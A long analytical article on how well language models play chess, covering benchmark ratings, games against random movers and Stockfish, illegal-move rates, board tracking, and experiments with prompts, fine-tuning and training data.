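| Model | Without thinking | With reasoning | Setting and number of games with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 220 | 1085 | medium, 22 |
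| GPT-5.1 | 487 | 1430 | high, 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 | 1072 | high, 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 378 | high, 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 | 1010 | high, 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107 | 157 | thinking, 6 |

GPT-5.5 is an exception. Its ratings at four reasoning settings, from low to extra high, range from 378 to 523, and the lowest setting has the highest rating. A game at extra high cost more than four dollars, and the play was not much better than random. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 1225 at low and 1587 at high. So chess skill can change a lot between versions even when the models reason, and a drop in play without reasoning may be unrelated to how much the network can compute in one pass. Developers may have trained some versions on more chess than others.

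### LLM Chess

The other large test of chat models began in 2024 with a class exercise in which two language models played each other. Maxim Saplin, an independent researcher, found that the games never finished. Telling one side that it was a beginner didn't help, because the other side still couldn't checkmate it. Saplin then replaced one model with a program that chose its moves at random, which seemed the easiest possible opponent.

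In the first results, no language model won a game against the random mover. Most had also lost more material than the random mover by the end, so their lack of wins was not only a failure to checkmate from winning positions. Stockfish won every game against the same opponent, in 32 moves on average, even with only a tenth of a millisecond per move.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on a benchmark of full games. Each model played Black in at least 30 games. For every move, the program opened a new conversation in which the model could ask for a picture of the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or submit a move. The model was not given the game's earlier moves. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or used ten conversation turns without moving, and a game that reached 100 moves by each side was a draw. The score is the percentage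 of games won plus half the percentage drawn.

Models without reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, compared with 45.4% for models with reasoning. They lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, compared with 24.4% for models with reasoning. Kolasani and colleagues say these averages cover the 44 models that scored above zero, but their results for individual models match the averages only if the 35 models that scored zero are included. Among the 29 models without reasoning that scored above zero, about half of the games were draws and about 40% ended in an instruction failure.

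These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Reasoning | Games | Score | Lost by instruction failure | Drawn at the move limit | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | yes | 48 | 100.0% | 0% | 0% | 5,040 |
| o1 (medium) | yes | 40 | 91.2% | 0% | 5.0% | 3,309 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | yes | 37 | 62.2% | 0% | 56.8% | 671 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 31 | 32.3% | 58.1% | 6.5% | 4,585 |
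| Qwen2.5-Max | no | 60 | 48.3% | 0% | 96.7% | 6 |
| GPT-4 | no | 33 | 45.5% | 0% | 90.9% | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 80 | 43.8% | 1.2% | 85.0% | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 42 | 40.5% | 11.9% | 69.0% | 263 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | no | 45 | 5.6% | 91.1% | 6.7% | 411 |

The token counts show which models answered at once. Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-4 used six to eight tokens per move, roughly what it takes to submit one, so they wrote almost nothing else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote hundreds of tokens per move, although they count as models without reasoning, Kolasani and colleagues' term for any model that its developer doesn't advertise as a reasoning model. The extra writing didn't help much, and Saplin's early experiments suggested that asking models to weigh their options before moving made them play worse.

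The models that answered at once and followed the instructions almost always drew, but this doesn't mean they defended well. The percentages for GPT-4.1 imply that in 80 games the random mover checkmated it ten times and it checkmated the random mover once. When Saplin had two random movers play each other, White won 10.5% of the games. GPT-4.1, playing Black, was therefore checkmated about as often as a random mover would have been.

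Kolasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual moves. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning before and after each move, and counted a drop of at least 30 percentage points as a blunder. GPT-4.1 Mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves and found the engine's best move on 4.1%. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing at random would find the best one about 3% of the time. The reasoning model o4-mini, at its medium setting, blundered on 4.2% of its moves and found the best one on 19.5%.

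The most direct comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. With thinking, it won 9 of 37 games and lost none. Without thinking, it won 2 of 42 and lost 10, five by checkmate and five by instruction failure, though these win and loss counts are inferred from percentages.

### Why the two tests disagree

Reasoning improves results in both the rating list and LLM Chess, but the two differ widely on how some models compare with random play. OpenAI's o1 scored 91% against the random mover in LLM Chess at medium effort. Its rating on the list is 148, which implies a score of only about 19% against a player rated 400. GPT-4 roughly matched the random mover in LLM Chess, but its rating of 6 implies a score of about 9% against the same 400-rated player.

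The treatment of illegal moves probably explains most of this. LLM Chess lets a model look up the legal moves and gives it several attempts on every turn. On the rating list, a model has to work out the legal moves itself, and its second illegal move loses the game. GPT-4 won none of its 33 games of LLM Chess even with this help, but it had no instruction failures, so the early reports that it could not finish a game depended on the prompts people were using.

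Kolasani and colleagues also rated their random mover at −122, after it played 1,000 games against each of the four weakest levels of Dragon, a commercial chess engine with levels matched to Chess.com ratings. The average Chess.com user is rated about 611. The best model they tested against the engine, o3 at low effort, reached 758, which is 880 points above the random mover. The gap on the rating list is similar, at 934 points, although o3's two ratings differ by almost 600. Comparing distances from random play is therefore more sensible than comparing the ratings themselves.

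None of the models without reasoning played Dragon in the paper. The *LLM Chess* leaderboard has since begun to combine results against the engine and the random mover into one Elo rating for each model. A model that has faced only the random mover and drawn nearly every game gets a rating close to the random mover's own.

### Whether a random opponent makes a model play badly

Some people doubt that games against a random mover measure skill at all. In an online discussion of Saplin's early results, one commenter argued that a language model might play weak moves in these games even if it could find better ones. A language model continues text in the manner of the text so far, and one player's senseless moves make the record look like a game between people who can't play, so weak moves fit.

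Another participant replied that records of games against a random mover probably show the random side losing badly, and that the prompt specifies a strong player. The first commenter doubted that many such records exist, citing an OpenAI paper according to which OpenAI's training data included only chess games between players rated 1800 or higher. Someone then found a game on Reddit in which a person crushed a random program, though one example doesn't show how common such records are.

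LLM Chess weakens the objection because it shows the model only the current position, not the moves that led to it. The model has no record of bad play to continue, although the position may still look strange, so some of the effect could remain. Kolasani and colleagues left out the move history for other reasons. Chess engines do without it, and in early trials it made some models worse at following the instructions.

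Kolasani and colleagues also tested models that were given the earlier moves. If the objection were right, the models should have played worse. Instead, Grok 3 Mini rose from 61.7% to 75.0% and o4-mini from 73.3% to 76.7%, both at low reasoning effort. With 30 games per setting, those gains could be chance. The fall in blunders is harder to dismiss as chance, from 9.1% to 3.5% of moves for Grok 3 Mini and from 11.2% to 1.6% for o4-mini. But the test does not fully answer the objection, which is about models that answer at once. Both models tested are reasoning models, which can work out in writing that the opponent is hopeless, and Kolasani and colleagues did not run the same test on a model that answers at once.

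Playing a random mover evidently doesn't ruin the play of every model that answers immediately. The best counterexample is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model that should be more likely than any chat model to follow bad moves with more bad moves. The rating list's log for April 2026 includes four games in which it checkmated the random mover within 17 moves.

The objection applies more directly to the rating list than to LLM Chess, because the list's prompt includes all the earlier moves. It may also be right more broadly, since chat models can play better than these tests suggest. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, described how another blogger got GPT-4o to play nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing the prompt.

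## Illegal moves and keeping track of the board

Many of the chat models' losses in full games came from illegal moves. The usual explanation is that the model has lost track of the pieces, and some writers conclude that language models have no internal representation of the board. The strength of this evidence depends on what the legality figures count and on what else can make an answer fail.

### Counting illegal moves

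A per-move rate is the share of a model's answers that break the rules. A per-game rate is the share of games with at least one such answer. If a model answers legally with probability p and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through m moves without an illegal one is p^m:

```
0.996^40 ≈ 0.85
0.93^40  ≈ 0.05
```

A model that makes legal moves 99.6% of the time would therefore complete about 85% of its 40-move games without an illegal move, while a model at 93% would complete about 5%. The table applies the formula to first-attempt legal-move rates from chessbenchllm's public rating list. The last column accounts for the list's rule that a player forfeits on its second illegal move.

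| Model, without reasoning | Legal per move | 40-move games with no illegal move | With at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 99.6% | 85% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 14% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 93% | 5% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 86.9% | 0.4% | 3% |

Errors are not really independent. *ChessArena* lets a model try five more times after a failed answer before it forfeits the game. In one set of 106 games, 28.2% of GPT-4.1's attempts failed. If errors were independent, six failures in a row would happen about once in 2,000 moves. GPT-4.1 made roughly 1,800 moves, so we would expect about one forfeit, but it forfeited 34 times. A model that fails in a position evidently tends to fail there again. If errors also cluster in certain games, more games will be free of them than p^m predicts.

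Per-game counts favour players that lose quickly, because they have less time to make an illegal move. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* describes one game its author played against each of the major models and notes when each first hallucinated. DeepSeek R1 did not hallucinate, but only because the author checkmated it early. OpenAI's o4-mini played far better and hallucinated after 15 moves. *Language Models Explore the Linguistics of Chess* (Schmid, Maag and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the average number of correct plies over 100 simulated games, in which GPT-2 models trained on chess notation moved for both sides.

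A tester can avoid the bias towards short games by posing separate positions and measuring the share that get a legal answer, but the result then depends on which positions the tester picks. Crowded boards seem harder. Across ChessArena's games, 5.5% of attempts were illegal when at least 24 pieces remained, compared with 1.6% when 12 or fewer did. Some of this difference may arise because weak models forfeit before reaching an endgame.

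### What makes an answer illegal

Some illegal moves come from a mistake about where the pieces stand. In the Ruy Lopez position from the opening section, GPT-3.5 answered 3...Qc8, although Black's bishop is on c8. A model needs only the current board to rule this out. Castling also depends on earlier moves, since a king that has moved may not castle, even if it has returned to its starting square. FEN records castling rights, but a model working from a list of moves has to find the earlier king move.

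The rule against exposing one's own king is different because it concerns the position after the move. Applying the rule as defined means making the move on an imagined board and checking whether the opponent could then capture the king, which takes one ply of lookahead.

A network can often recognize from a familiar pattern that a move would leave its own king in check, as with the Ruy Lopez knight that shields its king from a bishop, but in some cases the obvious pattern gives the wrong answer. If a rook on e8 checks a king on e4, the king blocks the rook's attack on e3. A list of the squares currently under attack would therefore omit e3, but a king that steps back to e3 is still in check. An en passant capture can also expose a king, because it removes two pawns from the same row at once. A test made up of such positions would measure lookahead better than an overall legality rate does,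 though even a perfect score would show only one ply of it.

A legal move can also fail because of how it is written. If White's knights on b1 and f3 can both reach d2, "Nd2" is ambiguous and a strict program will reject it. White must write "Nbd2" or "Nfd2". If one of the knights can't legally move, plain "Nd2" is correct, so the right notation depends on which moves are legal. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of 3,500 chess questions, avoids the problem by writing moves as starting and landing squares, such as "b1d2".

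The program that reads a model's answer may not find a move in it. *ChessArena* counts these parsing errors separately from illegal moves, which they can outnumber. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the strongest language model in the tournament, yet only 47.3% of its attempts produced a legal move, the second-lowest figure of all 37 entries. Another 51.1% were unreadable and 1.6% were illegal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered without reasoning, had 25.3% unreadable attempts and 0.6% illegal ones. A test that combined the two kinds of error would make both models look as if they had lost track of the board.

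### The four modes of ChessArena

*ChessArena*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, has four play modes with different rules about written thought:

| Mode | What the model sees | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | FEN | forbidden; the program rejects answers that contain any |
| Blitz | FEN | optional; meant for models without a reasoning stage |
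| Standard | FEN | required; meant for reasoning models |
| Blindfold | the moves so far, as a conversation | allowed; the prompt asks for a reconstruction of the game |

Only Bullet requires models to answer immediately, and they mostly did. DeepSeek-V3 broke this rule most often, in 3.4% of attempts. In full games, the prompt also included the last ten moves, because models given only the position often repeated moves until the game was drawn.

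Most models could not play effectively without a list of the legal moves, so most tournament entries, including every Bullet entry, received one. The five Bullet players had ratings between 1369 and 1583, compared with 1524 for a player that picked legal moves at random. Given the margins of error, none was clearly better than random, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was clearly worse. With the list, less than 3% of each model's attempted moves were illegal, and each model had five retries, so the low ratings mostly reflect weak legal moves.

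The chess engine Maia-1100 won all 44 of its games against language models, 40 of them by checkmate. It played seven of the 13 models, but only GPT-4o played it in Bullet mode, for eight games, so the result is weak evidence about how models play when they answer immediately. It also doesn't cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is rated level with Maia-1100 on the public rating list.

### Supplying the legal moves

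*ChessArena* also tested the models on 1,000 single positions from its games, with and without the list. The results here are for Bullet. A top-three move is one of the three that Stockfish rates highest. The random player chose such a move in 14.8% of positions.

| Model | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, no list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0% | 98.7% | 28.7% | 25.0% |
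| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.2% | 98.6% | 17.9% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 98.9% | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3% | 80.6% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 95.9% | 15.9% | 17.8% |

The list removed most of the illegal moves but did much less for the quality of play. Among legal answers, GPT-4.1 found a top-three move 39% of the time without the list and 25% with it. The other four models were also slightly better without it. Part of this difference is a selection effect, since a model without the list is more likely to find a legal move when the position is easy.

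Selection does not explain why GPT-4.1 found fewer top-three moves overall when it had the list. The drop in the table is small enough to be chance, but there is a similar one in Blitz mode, which allows written reasoning. On about 1,000 puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 15.9% without the list and 7.2% with it. *ChessArena* attributes this to models often skipping the analysis and just picking a move when they have a list. In one example, Qwen3-235B answered e4e5 immediately when it had the list. Without the list, it wrote a long analysis and chose f1c4, which the paper considers better. Neither answer was the normal recapture of a pawn on d4, and the analysis named the wrong opening. The paper's explanation also can't apply to Bullet mode, where the model writes no analysis with or without the list.

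A less reliable source reports a much larger effect from listing the legal moves. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026) posted a summary, written by Claude, of results from the benchmark site *ChessBench* (2026). According to the summary, a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The summary doesn't give the version of Opus or the number of positions. On the public rating list, every version of Opus tested without reasoning makes a legal move on its first attempt at least 90% of the time, so 8% suggests an unusual prompt or a problem with the answer format. The 27% failure rate with the list also suggests this, because a model can pick a move from a list without keeping track of the board.

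The summary also describes a "coherence" score, which multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. If 99.6% of moves are legal and a game has 40 moves, about 85% of games would have no illegal move, and the score would be about 0.996 × 0.85, or 0.85. This is close to a per-game rate, so the score is not comparable with per-move rates from other tests.

### Writing out the board

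A more direct test is to ask the model for the position. Wen and colleagues include 1,100 questions about the rules and the board, such as listing every piece in a FEN string or finding all the legal moves. In the state-tracking tasks, the model gets a FEN string and up to 15 further moves and must write the exact resulting FEN. The starting positions come from at least 30 plies into real games, so memorized openings help little.

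This benchmark's prompts asked the models to reason step by step, and even the runs labelled "non-thinking" produced text before the answer, averaging 1,236 tokens per question for GPT-5. With its reasoning stage on, GPT-5 got 97% of the rules and board questions right, but in some of its wrong answers across the benchmark it still misplaced a knight or described a piece that wasn't on the board.

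Wen and colleagues then added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the benchmark's tasks is to produce that list, but it accounts for only 100 of the 3,500 questions, so it could explain at most 3 points of either gain. The FEN already contained all the added information, so these models had trouble reading a position given in the prompt, which is a different problem from forgetting one.

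The benchmark handles pins incorrectly. Three tasks ask which squares a piece can capture on, control or protect, and the answer key lists no squares for a piece that is pinned to its king. In chess, a pinned rook can often still move along the line of the pin and may even capture the attacker, so a model that applied the rules correctly would lose marks in such positions.

Wen and colleagues also describe PGN2FEN, a 2025 benchmark by Aidan Cooper in which a model converts a game record into FEN. They report that it shows models failing to reconstruct the position after long sequences of moves. *ChessArena* similarly asked two reasoning models to rebuild 100 positions from the moves given in a conversation. DeepSeek-R1 got 5% exactly right, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking got 1%. Many answers had the wrong move number, and Doubao sometimes kept repeating the same two knight moves.

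Exact matching is a harsh standard, because a model that identified each square correctly 98% of the time, independently, would get all 64 right in only about 27% of positions. FEN also contains a move counter that has no effect on where the pieces can go. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes a more forgiving measure, the share of the true position's legal moves that are also legal in the model's reconstruction. If that share is p at every step, a continuation of m moves remains possible with probability p^m, so even small errors matter in long continuations. According to the paper, a correct reconstruction is strong evidence of state tracking, but a failed one may only mean that the model wrote the position badly.

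### No board, or an imperfect one

In its summary of *ChessBench*, Claude takes illegal moves as evidence that language models lack an adequate board model, but acknowledges that the models may instead have trouble deriving the legal moves. The models do have some information about the board, since they choose legal moves far more often than chance would predict. There are 4,032 ways to pair a starting square with a different landing square, and about 30 of them are legal in a typical position. Random pairs would therefore be legal less than 1% of the time, while the five Bullet models chose legal moves 56% to 75% of the time without a list of them.

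The results also depend heavily on format. *ChessArena* used the same positions in every mode, including Bullet, which supplies the FEN, and Blindfold, which supplies only the moves. DeepSeek-V3 has no reasoning stage, and its share of legal moves rose from 66.2% in Bullet to 78.5% in Blindfold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B also did better in Blindfold, and GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both. If these models made illegal moves mainly because they lost track during the game, Blindfold should have been much harder for them. It was much harder for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose share of legal moves fell from 82.5% in Standard mode to 44.6% in Blindfold.

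One explanation is that a list of moves resembles the game records in the training data more than FEN does. In Blitz, GPT-4.1's share of legal moves rose from 68.4% with FEN alone to 75.4% when the prompt also included the game in PGN. This supports the explanation, but some or all of the gain could have come from the extra information about the game.

The Blindfold results may not require models to track the whole board. *ChessArena* found that GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation. For example, after moving a bishop to h3, GPT-4.1 moved it on to e6. A model that keeps moving the same piece needs very little information about the rest of the board. GPT-4.1's legal and illegal answers both came after an average of 94 turns of conversation. *ChessArena* interprets this as a sign that such models don't reconstruct the board, although later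 positions also have fewer pieces, which could offset the difficulty of a longer history.

This shortcut is a much less plausible explanation for the full games played by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct or by Karvonen's small network, which learned from game records alone. Language models can therefore learn to keep track of a board well enough to play. The results for chat models fit better with an imperfect record of the board, which some formats make hard to use, than with no record at all, but the choice of format doesn't remove every error. In *ChessArena*, GPT-4.1 correctly identified what stood on a given square of a FEN string 98% of the time, but about 11% of the moves it then listed for that piece were illegal, even though it could reason in writing first.

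## Experiments on prompts, fine-tuning and training data

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays about as well as an ordinary club player, while the GPT-3.5 chat model of the same generation can barely finish a game. In the tests by Kolasani and colleagues, four versions of the chat model each lost all 30 games against the random mover because they failed to follow the instructions. The completion model and the chat model differ in their tuning and in the format of their input, and perhaps also in their training data. Their games alone can't show which difference matters, so researchers and hobbyists have tried changing one thing at a time.

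Neither of two early explanations for the completion model's chess ability, both based on tuning, fits the evidence. When Slatton announced the model's results in September 2023, he concluded that only the chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were unable to play. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. But OpenAI describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model, as an "InstructGPT 3.5 class model", according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), and OpenAI tuned InstructGPT heavily with human feedback too. Hackaday concluded nearly the opposite, that this tuning made the model better at answering a request for a move. But OpenAI also tuned its chat models to follow instructions, and the completion model plays well when given only a game record, without instructions.

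### Base and chat models against weak Stockfish

In November 2024 a blogger who writes as Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. Dynomight instructed every model to act as a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose the next move. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well and the others did very badly.

The test included both base and chat versions of some open models. If chat tuning were the whole problem, the base versions should have played well. They did not, and the gap between base and chat versions was far smaller than the gap among OpenAI's models. This surprised Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, who had assumed since the 2023 results that base models were generally decent at chess. Dynomight proposed four explanations:

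- Large enough base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games than other models.
- Some transformer designs suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model learns chess well only if chess makes up enough of its data.

Some details of the test may have held the open models back. A commenter on Rauno's post objected that Dynomight had given base models an instruction, when a bare game record would have suited them better. Dynomight also found that the open models played much worse if the prompt ended with a space after the move number. Many models encode a space and the word after it as a single token, so a prompt that already ends in a space forces the model to continue with a token that rarely appears there in its training data. Other problems like this may have gone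 unnoticed.

Dynomight ran the open models in quantised form, which saves memory by storing each of a network's numbers in fewer bits, here between five and six instead of the usual 16. Quantisation usually makes a model slightly worse, so it could explain part of the open models' weakness. It can't explain why the OpenAI chat models also lost, because Dynomight used those through OpenAI's own service.

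Dynomight also handled illegal moves differently for the open models and OpenAI's models. For the open models, Dynomight blocked every token that could not be part of a legal move. A model that was about to write an illegal knight move might therefore write "N" and then have to finish with a legal knight move it would never have chosen. OpenAI's service did not allow this, so Dynomight gave OpenAI's models up to ten attempts to produce a legal move and then played a random one for them. Some of the bad moves by OpenAI's chat models may therefore have been random, and Dynomight did not report how many. No model could lose by forfeit, and the open models lost by playing weak legal moves, so illegal moves alone do not explain their losses.

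### Repeating the game before moving

A week later Dynomight published a second round of experiments, which Willison summarized. After a lot of work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The changes that helped most were including three examples of a request with a correctly written answer, and having the model repeat all the moves of the game before adding its own, which Dynomight called regurgitation.

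Three examples are too few to teach a model chess and can only show it what kind of answer to give, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability it showed in the second round. On the public rating list, GPT-4o without reasoning is about 1,700 points below the completion model. If Dynomight's result carries over to that list, the choice of prompt changes the rating by more than a thousand points.

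Repeating the game record is not reasoning, because an exact copy can't contain a new intermediate conclusion, such as a note that a bishop is under attack. By move 40, though, the copy gives the network a few hundred extra forward passes to work out more about the board. This adds computation but hardly any sequential steps, as with the repeated mathematics problems that Greenblatt tested.

Repetition also changes the format. In an ordinary chat prompt, the model's answer starts after an instruction and a marker for the new turn. When GPT-4o repeats the game first, its move continues an unbroken game record, much as it would with a completion model. Dynomight's result can't separate this effect from the effect of extra computation. Putting the record in the user's message twice could separate them, because it would add computation while the answer would still begin in the usual place.

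Lichess (2024) hosts a game from 19 November 2024 that GPT-4o, using examples and repetition, won as White against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Lichess also records a game two days later that GPT-4o lost as White. In that game, a Ruy Lopez, GPT-4o's 16. f4 opened a diagonal towards its own king. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct replied 16...Nxd4, giving up a knight for a pawn. After White recaptured, Black's bishop took another pawn with check and attacked a rook, which it captured on the next move. Black ended up with a rook and two pawns for a knight and a bishop.

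The knight sacrifice makes sense only because of the bishop capture that follows, so the completion model may have represented that capture when it moved the knight. But the pattern is common in human games, and a model could have learned to take on d4 in roughly this position. Two games are almost no evidence of which model was stronger.

An older estimate fits the idea that the record of moves matters. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put ChatGPT at about 1000 Elo when it had the game's moves in algebraic notation and a suitable prompt. Its moves were consistently legal for the first 20 to 30 moves, after which its play tended to break down. This breakdown suggests that ChatGPT could not apply the rules reliably once the record became long, although the post took the earlier legal play as proof that it had fully learned them.

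### One block of moves or alternating messages

*Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* (Chapman, 2024) describes a more controlled experiment. Chapman used about 6,000 human games from Lichess, 500 games between versions of Stockfish, and 300 games by GPT-3.5 models. He picked a random point after the opening moves in each game and asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model, for the next move. Testing single moves this way keeps a bad early move from changing every later position, as it would in a full game.

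The basic prompt put the whole game into one user message and asked the model to act as a chess tutor who suggests moves at a 2000 Elo level. Chapman then varied the wording:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on illegal moves |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the 2000 Elo level | very little |
| Saying that the model plays White, which was false half the time | very little |
| Saying that the model plays Black | large, with better results as Black |
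| Repeating the request at the end of the user's message | much better |
| Adding three sample answers | much worse |

The last result seems to contradict Dynomight, whose examples helped GPT-4o a great deal. But Chapman's examples were three moves without their positions, and one of them, "aRxd3#", is written incorrectly. The correct notation for a rook on the a-file capturing on d3 with checkmate is "Raxd3#". A malformed example could easily make the answers worse.

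Chapman also tried a conversation in which the user and the model took turns writing one move each, which produced more illegal moves than the single block did. Across the prompts that nearly always got an answer in the form of a chess move, the illegal-move rate ranged from about 5% of positions to a little over 25%. For the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it was about 0.1% as White and 0.25% as Black. If errors were independent, a chat model with the best prompt would finish about one in eight 40-move games without an illegal move, while the completion model would finish at least nine in ten.

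This comparison tests more than chat against completion, because only the completion model's prompt had a tournament header. The header named Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi and always gave the result as a win for the side the model was playing. In Acher's experiments with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, changing the players and ratings had no significant effect, so the header probably explains little of a gap this large.

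Stockfish's evaluations showed no clear difference in quality between the legal moves that the chat model and the completion model produced with the best prompts. Chapman could compare quality only in positions where every prompt in the comparison had produced a legal move, which leaves out the positions that were hardest for the models. The evaluations also varied a lot. Even so, the result suggests that the chat model had kept much of the completion model's ability to choose good moves but was less reliable at producing legal ones.

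Chapman then fine-tuned the chat model separately on each prompt using best-of-N, in which a model gives several answers to the same question and trains on the best one. The training nearly eliminated the differences between wordings. The five models tuned on a single block of moves also chose the same move as one another more often than other pairs did. The models tuned on alternating messages still made more illegal moves. They agreed with the tuned single-block models less often than the untuned single-block model did, so the training had not led them to choose moves in the same way.

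A person who could play from one format could quickly adjust to the other, since they differ only by a few extra lines between the moves. Chapman concluded that fine-tuning a model in one format reveals little about what it could do in another. This matters for safety testing because evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to estimate the most it could do.

Commenters liked the experiment but thought the title claimed too much. One suggested that the alternating format might need more training examples. The same commenter suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a very small LoRA, a set of added numbers that is trained while the original network stays unchanged. A small LoRA could be enough to adjust the style of an answer but not to make the network's chess ability work in a new format. Another commenter pointed out that fine-tuning can fail for many reasons unrelated to format, such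 as an unlucky random starting point. This amount and kind of training did not close the gap in Chapman's experiment, but more training might have.

### Chess games in OpenAI's training data

OpenAI's December 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies how to train strong models with supervision from weaker ones, and one of its tests uses chess puzzles. An appendix, which Willison quotes, says that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, but only games by players rated 1800 or higher. A general web crawl would not filter games by rating, so OpenAI must have added these games deliberately.

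Willison thinks this explains why no other company's model had shown any talent for chess by November 2024. It also plausibly explains why the open models in Dynomight's first round played weakly. It would also explain how GPT-4o could play well after a change of prompt, if OpenAI trained it on similar data.

The disclosure can't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct outplays GPT-4, because OpenAI said GPT-4 was trained on these games and it still played badly in a chat. OpenAI did not say whether the GPT-3.5 models had the same data, or how many games it contained. A commenter under Rauno's post guessed that chess made up 1% to 4% of OpenAI's training documents, and a smaller share of the text because game records are short.

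The cut-off of 1800 is probably close to the early estimates of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's strength only by coincidence. The players above the cut-off would have an average rating well above 1800. A model that always picks the most probable move may also avoid some individual players' mistakes, because different players make different mistakes. A model that imitated these games perfectly should therefore have a rating above 1800.

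Chapman found that gpt-3.5-turbo chose better moves in games between players rated at least 1800 than in games between players rated below 1400. One possible reason is that the model adapts to the level of play so far. Another is that OpenAI's filter removed most of the weaker games, which would leave the model less familiar with the positions weak players reach.

### Training general models on chess

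If most models play badly because they were trained on too little chess, more chess training should help. In *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenLLaMA, an open base model with 3 billion parameters, on positions in FEN paired with Stockfish's top move. The resulting model, ChessLLM, answers with a move and no reasoning.

After training on half a billion tokens, the model made legal moves in 99.1% of 10,000 positions that came from the same sources as its training data but were not in it. After 2.75 billion tokens, it chose Stockfish's preferred move in 40.1% of positions. In full games, only a little over 90% of its first answers were legal, so for the matches that produced its rating, Zhang and colleagues let it try up to ten times per move and played the first legal answer.

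They reported an Elo rating of 1788, but their own match results don't support it. The table shows the results of 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels. The last column applies the Elo formula from the opening section to the middle of each level's rating range.

| Stockfish level | Level's rating | Won | Drawn | Lost | Reported ChessLLM rating | Rating implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
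| 0 | 1350–1440 | 61 | 10 | 29 | 1632 | about 1510 |
| 1 | 1450–1560 | 56 | 7 | 37 | 1753 | about 1570 |
| 2 | 1570–1720 | 30 | 1 | 69 | 1788 | about 1500 |

The highest rating, 1788, comes from the match that ChessLLM lost most heavily. A player with that rating should score about 70% against level 2, but ChessLLM scored 30.5%. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, recalculated the rating from the same games and got 1530. Tang notes that Zhang and colleagues updated the rating after each game using a weight they did not disclose. This method also makes the final rating depend on the order of the wins and losses. Tang also objects to allowing the model ten attempts at a legal move, which a tournament player doesn't get.

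Even a rating of 1530 is a large improvement for a model that could hardly play before. In Tang's tests on checkmate puzzles, the untuned OpenLLaMA produced a legal move only 5.5% of the time. ChessLLM also shows that a language model can learn to play from FEN, so chat models' trouble with FEN probably comes from their training data. But the result isn't evidence that general language training helps much with chess. Karvonen's network, which was 60 times smaller and trained only on chess games, reached nearly the same rating, although the two tests used different Stockfish settings.

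Zhang and colleagues attribute a 350-point improvement to adding positions from the late stages of games that Stockfish played against itself. The rest of the training data came from shorter games. A model can evidently learn to play well early in a game without learning to play well later on.

ChessLLM also won about 90% or more of its games against four other open models, but those games are hard to interpret. If an opponent failed to produce a legal move in 50 attempts, the program played either Stockfish's best move or a random one for it, with equal probability. A model that never produced a legal move would still have played Stockfish's best move on about half its turns. Zhang and colleagues wrote that ChessLLM was the only large language model able to complete full games, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been doing so since 2023.

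More recent work uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good moves instead of showing it the right ones. The models in these experiments are trained to write out their reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about immediate answers. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a separate chess network to grade each move. This often worked better than rewarding moves only as right or wrong, but every model stopped improving far below expert level. Further experiments suggested that the original models understood chess poorly, which reinforcement learning alone may be unable to fix.

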